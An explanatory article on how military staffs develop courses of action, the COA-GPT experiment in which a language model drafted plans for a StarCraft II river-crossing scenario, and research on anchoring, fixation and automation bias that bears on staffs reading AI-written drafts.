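# Anchoring on AI-Proposed Courses of Action in Military Planning

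## How a staff develops courses of action, and where a model's draft enters

A military staff is the group of officers and senior soldiers who gather information, work out plans and write orders for a commander. The commander sets the aim, gives guidance during planning, chooses the plan and is responsible for the outcome. The staff does most of the remaining work, with each section covering a function such as intelligence, maneuver, fires (artillery and other long-range weapons), supply or protection. According to *Military Decisionmaking Process*, a Center for Army Lessons Learned handbook for junior leaders, a staff member's job is to seek out information in their own area, work out what it means for the plan and make recommendations based on it.

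Halfway through this work, the staff develops courses of action (COAs), which are broad ways of accomplishing the mission that cover who does what, where, when, how and why. One example is "The armored brigade crosses the river in the north and takes the town from behind while the infantry holds the enemy in the south." Swapping north and south would make it a different COA. Neither is an order, because the timings and detailed instructions to each unit come later.

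US Army headquarters that have staffs use the military decision-making process (MDMP) to plan. *Military Decision-Making Process* (Kuczynski, 2023) describes it as a systematic way for commanders and staffs to apply critical and creative thinking to a problem. The U.S. Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020) divides it into seven steps. The table lists each step's inputs and outputs, and the last column lists text that a language model (a program such as ChatGPT that writes text in response to written instructions) could supply at that step.

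| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What a model could write |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Receipt of mission | An order from the headquarters above, or a mission the commander foresees | First guidance from the commander, a planning timeline, an early warning to subordinate units | A summary of the order, a timeline |
| 2. Mission analysis | The order, intelligence on enemy and terrain, the state of friendly units | A statement of the problem and the mission; tasks, facts, assumptions and limits; an estimate of the enemy; the commander's intent and planning guidance | A problem statement, a task list, a guess at the enemy's plan |
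| 3. COA development | The products of mission analysis and the commander's guidance | Several COAs, each with a sketch and a written statement | One complete COA, or several |
| 4. COA analysis (the war game) | The COAs and the enemy's likely responses | Improved COAs, a schedule that fits the units' actions together, a list of decisions the commander may face | Enemy moves, a record of the game, amendments |
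| 5. COA comparison | War-game results and evaluation criteria | Strengths and weaknesses of each COA, a recommendation | Scores and arguments |
| 6. COA approval | The staff's recommendation | The commander's choice, often with changes | The decision briefing |
| 7. Orders production, dissemination and transition | The approved COA | An operation plan or order in the hands of those who will execute it | The order and its annexes |

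Headquarters that combine several services use the joint planning process. As the U.S. Army Sergeants Major Academy teaches it, this process also has seven steps, with mission analysis, COA development and COA comparison in the same order.

A model that drafts the order in step 7 writes up a choice the commander has already made, but a model that drafts text in steps 2 and 3 does so while the choice is still open. The Center for Army Lessons Learned warns that errors made early in the process grow as planning continues. From here on, "AI draft" means a COA, problem statement or estimate that a language model wrote and that the staff sees before finishing its own version.

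The U.S. Army guide splits step 3, COA development, into six substeps: assess the situation, generate options, array forces, refine the concept, assign headquarters, and prepare the sketch and the statement. The staff generates options in the second substep, when it has little on paper to defend. A complete COA from a model looks like the product of the sixth, with the units already in place and the reasoning written out. A staff that starts with the model's COA sees a detailed plan before it has considered what the options are.

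Staffs seldom have ample time for this whole process. Harrell (2026), in *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III*, reports what Army observers see when division headquarters fight simulated campaigns in Warfighter Exercises. A division's plans cell has nine authorized posts, and once the fighting starts it typically gets one working group a day to cover several steps. COA development usually falls to the cell's own planners and may not get enough time or scrutiny from the rest of the staff. Many divisions try to combine COA development and the war game in one meeting, which Harrell says does not work because the war game needs the finished products of COA development. In the daily routine that observers typically see, the plan goes straight from COA development to targeting, and the plans cell never war-games it. Harrell thinks a properly manned cell should be able to complete the whole process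 in about two days, but that completing it daily is unrealistic, "especially for multiple courses of action."

The shortage that a fast draft would relieve existed before language models. Unfortunately, staffs tend to skip the war game, which is the step most likely to expose a bad draft.

### Why several options, and when one will do

The Lightning Press' *Military Decision Making Process (MDMP)*, a commercial publisher's extract of doctrine, says the MDMP helps leaders "develop, analyze, and compare alternative courses of action." The main reason to develop alternatives is to compare them. The risk in a northern crossing is hard to judge until someone has worked out the drawbacks of a southern one. A second course of action also gives the commander something to fall back on if the enemy moves, and the war game often reveals a feature of one course of action that improves another.

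The staff screens each course of action (COA) against five criteria before it goes forward. A COA is feasible if the force can carry it out with the time, space and resources it has. It is acceptable if the advantage is worth the cost and risk, and suitable if it accomplishes the mission within the commander's guidance. It is distinguishable if it differs significantly from the other COAs. The Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process* defines a complete COA as one that addresses all the tasks.

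A planner can apply four of these five criteria to a single COA. The fifth, distinguishability, compares COAs with one another, so it is the only one that tests how widely the staff has searched. It is a weak test, because two COAs that both cross in the north, one led by tanks and the other by infantry, might pass. No screening criterion can show that the best option was never written down.

The commander decides how many COAs the staff develops. Field Manual 5-0, the Army's current planning manual, lets a commander who is short of time limit the number. When time is very short, the commander may direct a single COA, with branches (prepared variations) in case the enemy does something unexpected. The staff then aims for an acceptable COA it can finish in time rather than the best one. In Joint Publication 5-0, the manual for joint headquarters, the commander's guidance and the time available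 also limit the number of COAs.

Planning from a single directed COA is therefore legitimate, because a commander has weighed the time against the risk, knowingly given up the comparison and taken responsibility for doing so. If a staff ends up with one real option because a model's draft was already on the screen when it sat down, nobody has made that decision. But staffs cut the number of COAs because each one takes hours of work, and a model can write a second and a third with almost no extra work, so in principle the same tool could widen the search.

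### COA-GPT, a worked case

*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) gives enough detail to follow one such draft from prompt to plan. Goecks and Waytowich, both at the Army Research Laboratory, built their system on GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from late 2023. Current models have long surpassed it, so the paper is out of date as a measure of capability, but the system's design is still instructive.

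The prompt, which is all the text the model receives, began with standing instructions to act as an assistant to military commanders and develop as many COAs as they specified, so that they could "pick their favorite one." It then gave a few lines of doctrine, which listed six forms of maneuver (including envelopment and frontal attack), four offensive tasks and three defensive tasks. The mission that followed was for friendly forces to cross a river from west to east "via multiple bridges", destroy all hostile forces and seize an objective in the far corner of the map. The terrain description listed four bridges with their coordinates, and a data file gave the type and exact position of every unit on both sides. A second version of the system also received a satellite image with the forces marked on it.

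Within seconds, the model returned a name for the COA, an overview of the strategy and one command for each friendly unit, either to move to a point and fight whatever it met on the way or to engage a particular enemy unit. Software turned this into a map with arrows and a short summary for the human reviewer. The sample plan Goecks and Waytowich print is titled "Operation Multiple Bridges". The mission statement had already referred to more than one bridge, so at least part of the plan's shape came from the model's input.

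The overview template instructs the model to explain why its COA is feasible, acceptable, suitable and distinguishable, which are four of the five screening criteria. The fifth is a formality here, since "complete" means only that every friendly unit has a command. A draft in this format therefore includes an argument that the COA passes the screen, and the staff officer who should apply the criteria reads that argument first.

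To revise a COA, the reviewer typed an instruction in plain text and the model wrote the COA again. For the experiment, Goecks and Waytowich fixed the wording of two rounds of instructions in advance. The first told the model to send both aviation units against the enemy's aviation. The second assigned one bridge to the scout unit alone and split the remaining ground forces into two groups, each heading for enemy artillery. The second instruction rearranges most of the plan, so revising a draft can change more than its details. But because the instructions were the same for every draft, they don't show how a person reacts to reading one.

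The test used a modified version of the computer game *StarCraft II*, with 16 friendly units against 17 hostile ones. The game's built-in program moved the defenders to fixed positions at three crossings and flew one aviation unit on a set patrol. A side scored 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit it destroyed, and lost 10 for each of its own units that was destroyed or retreated over a bridge. Goecks and Waytowich generated five COAs for each version of the system and ran each COA ten times. They compared the results with the published scores of earlier programs trained by trial and error on the same scenario, and with 15 games by a human expert who controlled the units live with mouse and keyboard.

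Without human feedback, the text-only version of COA-GPT beat all the earlier programs on average score, and the version with the image roughly equaled them. Feedback raised the scores further, and the best version scored 3.4 percent below the human expert. Even after feedback, COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the other methods. The researchers attribute this to COA-GPT giving each unit a single command at the start, while the other methods could redirect units throughout.

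These results support only the claim that the model could write a plan that worked in this game against a defender that did not adapt. The score did not account for fuel or ammunition, and the model was given the position of every enemy unit, which no staff ever has. The expert was playing the game rather than planning with a staff, so the experiment does not compare a model's COAs with planners' COAs in quality or time. Goecks and Waytowich conclude that commanders working with the system can explore "a broader range of operational possibilities", but they have no data on this. In the test, they prompted the model for "a single military course of action". They generated five COAs per version as repeated samples for the statistics, and no commander chose among them.

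The spread of scores shrank with feedback. The researchers attribute that spread to the diversity of the COAs, because the game is nearly deterministic. The same two instructions apparently made five different drafts more alike, though plans with similar scores can still differ.

In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (2025), Gallitelli, an Italian Army major, uses COA-GPT as his case study and worries about scores of this kind. He compares them to the body count in Vietnam, where units inflated enemy losses to please their superiors. According to a later history he cites, only 2 percent of American commanders thought the figure was an effective measure of success. The parallel is loose, since a game counts its casualties correctly, but he is still right that a plan can score well on the chosen measures and do badly in ways nobody measured. He also lists predictable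 results among the unsolved problems in research on AI in military planning, and a staff whose options all resembled the model's would have that problem.

### The tools in 2026

COA-GPT is still experimental. The Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes it as a testbed. Soldiers tried it in July at Project Convergence Capstone 6, a large Army exercise in California, and leaders can now direct it by drawing on a shared map. One of the laboratory's next questions is how generative AI changes the work of planning staffs.

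At the end of the same exercise, the Army declared a new command system, Next Generation Command and Control, ready for use across the force. The system lets every echelon up to corps run AI applications, according to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026). The general whose division tried it out calls it "functional but not optimized" in Army Times' *Army’s new battlefield command system ready to scale* (2026). Onebrief, the vendor of the system's planning software, claims in *Compressing Army Planning Timelines from Hours to Minutes* that planners cut complex planning cycles from hours to as little as 30 minutes.

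Staffs also have access to general-purpose chatbots. Task & Purpose's *Your next Army Field Manual might be written with AI* reports that the Army's doctrine writers use CamoGPT, an Army chatbot, and GenAI.mil, a Defense Department site that offers Gemini and ChatGPT. Officers also use AI in school. In the U.S. Army's *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration*, a student describes how her class, with little earlier experience of AI, worked it into a traditional staff process.

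### Anchoring, fixation and automation bias

Suppose a model's draft puts the main effort, the attack that gets the most troops and support, in the north. The staff reads the draft, works for a day and briefs a plan that does the same. Three different things may have gone wrong.

The staff may have considered the whole front but moved the main effort only a few kilometers from where the draft put it, when its own analysis warranted a much larger shift. This is anchoring, in which a value or proposal considered first pulls the final judgment toward it more than its information justifies. Or the staff may have produced three courses of action that all attack in the north, as the draft does, because the draft's features kept steering the search and no other axis came to mind. Psychologists call this fixation. Finally, the staff may have kept the northern attack even though its own logistics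 estimate rules it out, for example because the only road cannot carry enough fuel. This is automation bias, which means following a machine's advice, or missing what the machine missed, despite available evidence against it.

The errors can occur together, but each requires a different test. To detect anchoring, a researcher would give a similar staff a draft with the main effort in the south and see whether the final plan also moved south. To detect fixation, the researcher would compare the staff's range of options with that of a staff that saw no draft. To detect automation bias, the researcher would check whether the headquarters had the contrary evidence at the time and what the staff did with it. The errors can also occur separately. A staff might list four axes and still settle too close to the draft's, while another might think of only one axis but drop it promptly when the fuel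 figures come in.

Unlike automation bias, anchoring can happen without a machine. A staff can anchor on a commander's napkin sketch or last year's plan, and planners have long known that a group stops considering alternatives to its own first idea. Harrell recommends that the plans cell brief its work face to face to the cell that takes it over, partly because the newcomers notice refinements that the original team misses "after days of admiring the same problem." A model's draft could anchor a staff more or less strongly than a colleague's, since some planners will trust the machine too much and others will discount it on sight.

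The north may be the best place to attack, in which case a staff that follows the draft there has taken good advice and saved a day. A plan that resembles the draft therefore does not prove bias. The MDMP is meant to keep several options open until the staff has war-gamed them and the commander has chosen. The worry is that a first draft may narrow those options and keep the staff from considering ones it would have found, tested and perhaps preferred had it started without a draft.

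## How anchors pull estimates, and whether a plan can be an anchor

The best-known demonstration of anchoring comes from *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974). Participants watched the spin of a wheel numbered from 0 to 100 and rigged to stop at either 10 or 65. They then said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, and estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 percent among people who saw 10 and 45 percent among people who saw 65. The number on the wheel was irrelevant to the question, so it could not justify the 20-point gap.

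Most later experiments keep the two questions but drop the wheel, so that the number simply appears in the first question. Jacowitz and Kahneman, in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, turned this into a method of measurement. They first collected estimates from a calibration group that saw no anchor, then took the 15th and 85th percentiles of those answers as the low and high anchors for everyone else. Their anchoring index divides the difference between the two groups' estimates by the difference between the anchors:

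anchoring index = (median estimate after the high anchor − median estimate after the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel, this gives (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10) = 20 ÷ 55, or about 0.36. The index is 0 if the anchors made no difference and 1 if the estimates moved as far apart as the anchors. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) gives about 0.49 as the usual human figure.

The same calculation works for planners. Suppose one group reads a draft that allows 4 days for a river crossing and a similar group reads a draft that allows 12. If their median estimates are 6 and 10 days, the index is the 4-day gap between the estimates divided by the 8-day gap between the drafts, or 0.5. *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* found that individual anchoring scores are mostly unreliable, so the index describes the groups and can't be used to pick out susceptible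 officers.

### Three accounts of the pull

Psychologists agree much more about the anchoring effect than about its cause. Their three main explanations lead to different predictions about an officer who reads "ten days" in a draft but would have estimated six without it.

Tversky and Kahneman themselves attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment. A person starts at the anchor, decides it is too high or too low, and adjusts until they reach a plausible value. Since a range of values may seem plausible, the person stops at the edge nearest the anchor. Read the Sequences recounts another of their experiments, in which students estimated the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. The median estimate was 512 when the sequence started with 1 and 2,250 when it started with 8. The correct answer is 40,320. Presumably both groups multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upward, but by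 far too little.

On this account, the officer thinks ten days is too slow, comes down to nine, then to eight, and stops because eight no longer looks wrong. Lee and Morewedge (2021) explain that uncertain people anchor more because they have a wider range of plausible values, which leaves more room for error. The account also predicts that a hurried officer will stop sooner, but *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports four studies with 898 people in which time made no confirmed difference to anchoring.

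Selective accessibility, which Strack and Mussweiler proposed in 1997, explains anchoring as an effect of memory. Simply Psychology's *Anchoring Bias & Adjustment Heuristic* describes their experiments, in which people judged, for example, whether the Brandenburg Gate was taller or shorter than a given figure and then estimated its height. To make the comparison, people look for facts that would fit the anchor, and those facts are then the easiest to recall when they make their estimate. An officer who checks whether a crossing could take ten days would remember bridging equipment that arrived late and a road that jammed, which are true but all support a longer estimate. If this account is right, the officer can defend the inflated figure in good faith, and a draft with written reasons gives him supporting facts without his having to recall them. Listing reasons why the anchor might be wrong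 should also weaken its effect.

In the third account, Frederick and Mochon's scale distortion theory (2012), the anchor changes how the officer uses numbers without changing his beliefs about the crossing. He still pictures a fairly slow crossing, which he would have put at six days without the draft. Next to the draft's ten days, six seems quick, so he says eight. The distortion should affect only estimates in days. The figure should not change his answer when he is asked which crossing site is best or how much fuel the force needs.

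A number in a draft can bias the officer's whole picture of the operation if anchoring works through selective accessibility, but only one line of the estimate if it works through scale distortion.

The evidence doesn't settle which theory explains anchoring. Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *The Open Anchoring Quest Dataset*, pooled 96 studies with 21,359 participants and note that no theory is generally accepted, partly because of failed replications. In one of these, Harris and colleagues (2019) failed to replicate a key result for selective accessibility. The results of *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people (the researchers fixed their predictions and analyses in advance), also fit selective accessibility less well than they fit adjustment or accounts that attribute anchoring to the judge's uncertainty. Cognitive load, meaning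 a second demand on people's attention, did increase anchoring in that experiment, so the null results on time may offer little reassurance about a nine-person plans cell in the middle of a simulated war.

### Whether expertise protects

Two classic studies suggest that staff officers' professional expertise may not protect them from anchoring. In *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate*, Northcraft and Neale (1987) had estate agents and students value houses after seeing different listing prices, and the listing price influenced the agents about as much as the students. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) tested experienced legal professionals on criminal sentencing. In one of their experiments, which *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) describes, the participants threw two dice before deciding on a sentence. The dice came up as 3 or 9, and the sentences were higher after a 9, even though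 the participants had thrown the dice themselves and could hardly have mistaken the result for evidence.

*The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices* (Brewer, Chapman and colleagues, 2007) found that irrelevant anchors also had large effects on doctors' estimates of risk, and that making the doctors accountable for their answers did not reduce those effects.

But Mayer, in *Navigating Anchor Relevance Skillfully*, found the opposite in two preregistered experiments with 567 people in total. The researchers trained some participants in a perceptual estimation task before showing everyone anchors, and the trained participants anchored less than the untrained ones. More extreme anchors had a stronger effect on estimates, while the relevance of the anchor made no clear difference.

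The largest summary of the field is *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, by Schley and Weingarten. It combines 2,601 effect sizes and finds an average effect of 0.825 standard deviations, which is large by the standards of psychology and stays large after corrections for publication bias (the tendency of journals to print positive results). Chance doesn't explain about 94 percent of the variation between results, so the effect differs from one setting to another. The paper reports that it shrinks or vanishes when the anchor is a random number or belongs to a different dimension from the answer. An earlier version, *50 Years of Anchoring*, reports that knowledge also reduces it.

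The wheel and dice experiments made anchoring famous, but random anchors turn out to be among the weaker kinds. Unlike a random number, a number in a model's draft concerns the quantity the officer has to estimate and comes from a source that may know something about it. The 1,968-person experiment found that less relevant anchors pulled estimates less. If that holds for staffs, laboratory results with random numbers will understate the pull of a draft. Mayer's null result on relevance makes this inference less certain.

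What the experts had learned may explain the other conflict, over expertise. Mayer's participants had trained for the estimation task itself. Estate agents and judges have long careers but get poor feedback, because judges can't check a sentence against a correct length afterward, and the price of a house depends in part on what the seller asked for it. On Lee and Morewedge's account, training helps because it narrows the range of values that seem plausible, and years of service without feedback don't necessarily do that. A meta-analysis of legal studies, quoted in Palo Alto University's *Anchoring effects might have undesirable consequences*, found large effects, signs of publication bias and only a hint that legal expertise matters.

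If this reading is right, experience with the particular quantity being estimated protects an officer from anchoring, and rank does not. An engineer officer who has timed a dozen bridge builds can estimate the next one within a narrow range. But he has very little to go on when he estimates how many days an enemy brigade will hold the far bank under fire, and he can't check that estimate in a peacetime exercise.

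Urging people to be accurate does little to reduce anchoring. Tversky and Kahneman found that paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. The meta-analysis associates incentives with smaller effects, but the 1,968-person experiment varied incentives directly and found little or no difference.

### What a plan has in place of a scale

Participants in all of these experiments answered with a number. A course of action contains numbers, but it also has a concept, such as crossing in the north with armor while the infantry holds in the south, and commanders choose between these concepts.

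Anchors do not have to be numbers. According to *Anchoring effect* on Kris Yotam's wiki, the idea began in psychophysics, the study of how people judge physical stimuli, where researchers noticed that people used the first and last items in a series as standards for the rest. Oppenheimer, LeBoeuf and Brewer (2008) used a hand movement as the anchor. People drew lines before estimating lengths, and those who drew long lines gave higher estimates than those who drew short ones.

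Still, a line and a length are both magnitudes, so a person can carry a sense of "large" from one to the other. Even then the transfer is fragile, since the meta-analysis found only weak effects for anchors from a different dimension. Units alone can change the result. In *Is 7300 m equal to 7.3 km?*, Wong and Kwong (2000) reported that the two expressions have different anchoring effects despite having the same meaning. A draft that gives a crossing time of 240 hours may therefore pull estimates differently from one that gives ten days.

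A concept has no such scale. Nobody can say how many units separate an envelopment in the north from a night infiltration in the south, or name the plan that lies halfway between them. The anchoring index can't be calculated without numbers to subtract. It also doesn't mean much to say that a staff adjusted too little from an envelopment, and scale distortion can't occur without a scale.

Of the explanations for numerical anchoring, only selective accessibility applies easily to plans. An officer who asks whether the northern attack could work may well collect facts in its favor, even when no number is involved. But this explanation has also done worst in recent tests. Calling a staff "anchored" on a concept is therefore an analogy for now, and the numerical experiments are poor evidence for it. Research on fixation is more relevant.

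The classic anchoring findings apply directly to the numbers inside a plan, such as force ratios, the hour of attack, the length of each phase, expected losses and days of supply, because somebody has to estimate them. Some features that look like part of the concept are also quantities. The position of the main effort can be measured in kilometers along the front, and the size of the reserve as a share of the force.

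These numbers can affect the concept too, but less easily than one might expect. The best evidence comes from Brewer and colleagues, who measured estimates and decisions in the same study. The anchors greatly changed doctors' estimates of risk, but doctors given high and low anchors chose the same treatments. *Anchoring in Economics*, a meta-analysis of 53 studies on what people will pay or accept for goods, also found only a moderate effect, smaller than early experiments had reported.

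An error in an estimate often changes a choice only if it pushes the estimate across a threshold. Suppose the staff has its bridging equipment for eight days. If anchoring moves the estimated crossing time from four days to six, the crossing is still feasible. A shift from six days to nine would make it fail the feasibility test, and the staff would drop the whole concept from the comparison. Anchoring does the most harm when an estimate is near a threshold, and staff planning has many of them, in the screening criteria and in limits on fuel, ammunition and daylight.

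### When moving toward the draft is right

In the wheel experiment, any pull toward the wheel's number is a mistake. But a model's estimate may be good, and then a staff would be wrong to ignore it.

Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, disputes the interpretation of an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues (2022). Online workers predicted whether students would pass a class, with help from an AI model. The researchers told them that the model was 85 percent accurate and chose training examples to match, although its accuracy in the main task of the second experiment was around 60 percent. When the model was wrong, workers who saw its predictions did worse than workers who didn't, and the researchers called this anchoring bias. Collins replies that the workers had every reason to trust the model, and that they did much better than the unaided group when it was right.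 They could have avoided the harm only by ignoring the model altogether. He would treat the model's prediction as a prior, a starting belief weighted by the evidence for its accuracy.

He is right about the experiment, I think most statisticians would agree, and his argument can be put into numbers.

 The usual measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from a person's own first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

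weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Say the staff's own estimate for the crossing is 6 days, the model's is 10, and the staff settles on 9. The weight of advice is (9 − 6) ÷ (10 − 6) = 0.75.

Whether 0.75 is too much depends on how accurate the two estimates are. Suppose neither source is systematically high or low, their errors are independent, and the errors have a standard deviation of 2 days for the staff and 3 days for the model. The best combination weights each source by its precision, 1 divided by the square of its standard deviation. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) uses the same rule in its model of how people combine advice with their own beliefs. The staff's precision is 1/4 and the model's is 1/9, so the best weight on the model is (1/9) ÷ (1/4 + 1/9) = 4/13, or about 0.31. The staff should have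 moved from 6 days to about 7.2.

The staff's own estimate has a standard deviation of 2 days. Combining it with the model's figure at the best weight would reduce that to about 1.7 days. By moving to 9, the staff gave the model's figure a weight of 0.75, which raises the standard deviation to about 2.3 days. Any weight above 8/13, or about 0.62, leaves this staff less accurate than if it had never seen the model's figure.

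Swapping the two standard deviations makes the model the better estimator. The best weight on its estimate becomes 9/13, about 0.69, so the staff that moved to 9 days was nearly right. An observer who saw only the numbers 6, 10 and 9 could not tell the two cases apart.

The best weight for the model's estimate also depends on how independent it is of the staff's. A staff and a model that work from the same intelligence report tend to make similar errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight in the original example falls from 4/13 to 1/7, because the model adds less new information. Planners can also destroy this independence by typing their own estimate into the prompt. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* tested one language model, gpt-oss-120B, for anchoring. Its anchoring index was 0 on general-knowledge questions but between 0.90 and 1.01 on questions about invented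 quantities, where it essentially returned the anchor. How long a future crossing will take is closer to the second kind of question, so a model estimate that matches the staff's six days may only be repeating the prompt.

Collins thinks people usually move too little toward AI advice, and there is evidence for this. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 people judged from photographs whether someone was over 21, saw an AI recommendation and could then revise their judgment. The AI was right 76 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for the participants' first judgments. Even so, 78.6 percent of the judgments didn't change, though many of these already agreed with the AI. On average, participants gave the recommendation less weight than their own view. Those who thought the AI was more accurate moved further toward its recommendation, and those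 who were confident in themselves moved less.

This offers little reassurance about drafts, because the participants committed to an answer before they saw the AI's. In an anchoring experiment, participants see the outside number first. People in both kinds of experiment stay too close to their starting point, which is their own estimate in the first kind and the outside number in the second. A staff that reads the model's draft before doing its own work is in the same position as participants in an anchoring experiment. It also has no first estimate on record, so nobody can calculate its weight of advice afterward.

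### Whether the AI label matters

A draft might pull estimates more or less strongly because it comes from a machine. Liu and Sinchaisri used both AI and human labels in an experiment with 69 people, who played an online game about running a city. In each round, the players forecast a figure for a municipal task, received a number as advice and made a final forecast. The advice carried one of three labels: enterprise AI, personal AI or human expert.

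In rounds that showed advice from both AIs, the players gave weight to each and kept about one-third on their own first forecast. The AI labels didn't stop them from using the advice. This doesn't show whether they would have given more weight to advice labeled as human, and 69 players are too few to reveal a small difference.

Studies disagree on whether people respond more to an AI label or a human one. Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) gave laypeople identical advice under either label, and the two labels produced similar revisions when Kovach and colleagues replotted the data. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, attributed identical track records to an AI, a human forecaster or a random device in an experiment with 900 people. A better record raised people's expectations most when they thought it belonged to the human. *Algorithm appreciation*, by contrast,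 found that laypeople followed advice more closely when they believed an algorithm had produced it. Professional forecasters in that research relied on the algorithm less than laypeople did, which made them less accurate. Staff officers may resemble the professionals, but none of these studies tested people who were planning an operation.

People's opinion of an adviser also poorly predicts how far they will follow it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a charitable donation with a chatbot, another person or nobody. They rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, but donated about the same amount in all three conditions. Surveying officers about whether they trust their planning tool would therefore reveal little about its effect on their estimates.

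The content of advice may matter more than whether people think it comes from an AI. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) asked people to choose between two index funds, one better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised correct choices by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund cut them by almost 30. Human advisers with a financial incentive to persuade were significantly less effective. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), the model's messages were roughly four times as long as those of human persuaders, and the humans did about equally well whether or not listeners thought they were an AI. A model's draft keeps its length and fluency when a staff officer pastes it into a briefing under his own name.

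## How a first solution blocks a better one

Fixation can occur without a number, so it can affect the concept of a plan as well as its figures. The interfering idea comes from the person's own memory in puzzle and chess experiments, and from an example shown by the researchers in engineering design experiments. A model's draft is also an example shown to the staff, though it will often resemble plans they already know.

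### Luchins's water jars

The psychologist Abraham Luchins published the classic experiment in 1942. *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014) describes one of its problems. Jar A holds 21 units of water, jar B holds 127 and jar C holds 3, and the task is to measure out exactly 100. The solution, B − A − 2C, is to fill B, then pour from it into A once and into C twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100.

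Luchins's participants solved five introductory problems this way. They then met problems such as measuring 20 units with jars that hold 23, 49 and 3. The practiced method works here (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20), but so does filling the 23-unit jar and pouring off 3 units once. *Inflexibility of Experts*, by Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, reports that over 80 percent of participants missed the short method.

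So far the habit had only made them pour more than necessary. Luchins then gave them a problem that the practiced method could not solve, for example measuring 25 units with jars of 28, 76 and 3. The practiced method, B − A − 2C, gives 42, while A − C gives 25. Among people who had done the introductory problems, 64 percent failed, compared with 5 percent of a control group that had skipped them.

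Psychologists use the term Einstellung effect, after a German word for a mental set, for the way a first solution blocks a better one. Practice with one method made people worse at an easy problem because that method came to mind at once and had always worked, so they had no reason to look for another.

Crooks and McNeil varied the number of introductory problems from 0 to 40 and found that flexibility fell steadily as the number rose. If planning works the same way, a staff that has seen a model's drafts succeed in a dozen exercises will be more likely to miss a better plan than a staff reading its first draft.

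### Chess players who thought they were looking elsewhere

Luchins's participants had learned their method minutes earlier, so they were hardly experts in it. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet studied chess players, who have numerical ratings, and could measure how much a familiar idea worsens an expert's performance.

Their main position contained two ways to win. One was the smothered mate, a five-move sequence that every serious player learns. In it, White gives up the queen to lure a black piece onto the black king's only escape square. The other win was less familiar but took only three moves. The researchers asked players to find the shortest win, set no time limit and had them think aloud. Experts who missed the three-move win then saw the same position with one bishop moved, so the smothered mate no longer worked. Weaker players saw only this second version.

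| Players | Standard deviations above the average player | Found the short win with the smothered mate available | Found it with the smothered mate removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 5.5 | 100% | not tested |
| International Masters | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 4 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Masters | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 2 | not tested | 63% |
| Class B | 1 | not tested | 13% |
| Class C | 0 | not tested | 0% |

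Every expert who had missed the short win found it once the familiar one was removed, so lack of knowledge can't explain the failure. With the smothered mate available, International Masters did about as well as Class A players did without it, and the other two groups that struggled showed a similar drop. The drop was equivalent to about three standard deviations of skill, a gap at which the weaker player has almost no chance of winning a game. The groups had only 6 to 11 players each, but a second experiment with other positions found a gap of similar size.

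Asking players for the shortest win did not prevent the error. They all saw the smothered mate first, then looked for something shorter. Those who failed gave up after a median of 8 or 9 seconds, while the grandmasters needed about 7 to succeed. Bilalić and colleagues conclude that the short win came to the grandmasters' minds in those few seconds because they had it more firmly in memory, not because they tried harder.

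Other experts badly underestimated the effect. Twelve of them looked at both solutions and predicted that 74 percent of Masters and 59 percent of Candidate Masters would find the shorter one. One commented that no Master would miss it, but nine of the eleven did.

To learn what players did in those seconds, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) recorded the eye movements of a new group in *Why good thoughts block better ones*. The players said they were searching for a better solution, but they kept looking at the parts of the board that belonged to the one they had. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, a later review by the same researchers, explains this as a loop. A familiar pattern directs attention to the features that fit it, and what the player then notices supports the pattern. The player's growing confidence keeps attention where it is, even though the search feels open-minded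 to the player.

The effect also persisted after the familiar solution was removed. Experts who had first struggled with the two-solution position took 78 seconds to solve the version without the smothered mate, compared with 37 seconds for experts who started with that version. Similarly, a staff that reads a draft and discards it may take longer to find a different plan than a staff that never saw the draft.

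In the chess experiment most like planning, players fixated on a reason for rejecting a plan. The researchers showed three related positions to 12 players who specialized in the same opening. In the first, a standard attacking plan works. In the second, a bishop stands on a different square and spoils the plan, so the players rightly rejected it. The third position keeps the bishop there, but other changes make the plan good again. Four of the five grandmasters found it, and none of the seven other players did. Most players mentioned the plan and dismissed it. A military staff could make the same mistake if a draft rules out the south because the bridge there is down. The planners may go on treating the south as closed even after the engineers report a usable ford.

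Stronger players were less likely to fixate on the familiar solution throughout these experiments, contrary to the popular idea that experts are the most rigid. In the second experiment, which asked only for the best move, the strongest players often saw it immediately, so they never had to look past the familiar one. But all the Candidate Masters, who are very good at chess, failed in the position with the smothered mate. Most staff officers have planned fewer river crossings than a Candidate Master has played games, and they seldom learn how a rejected plan would have turned out.

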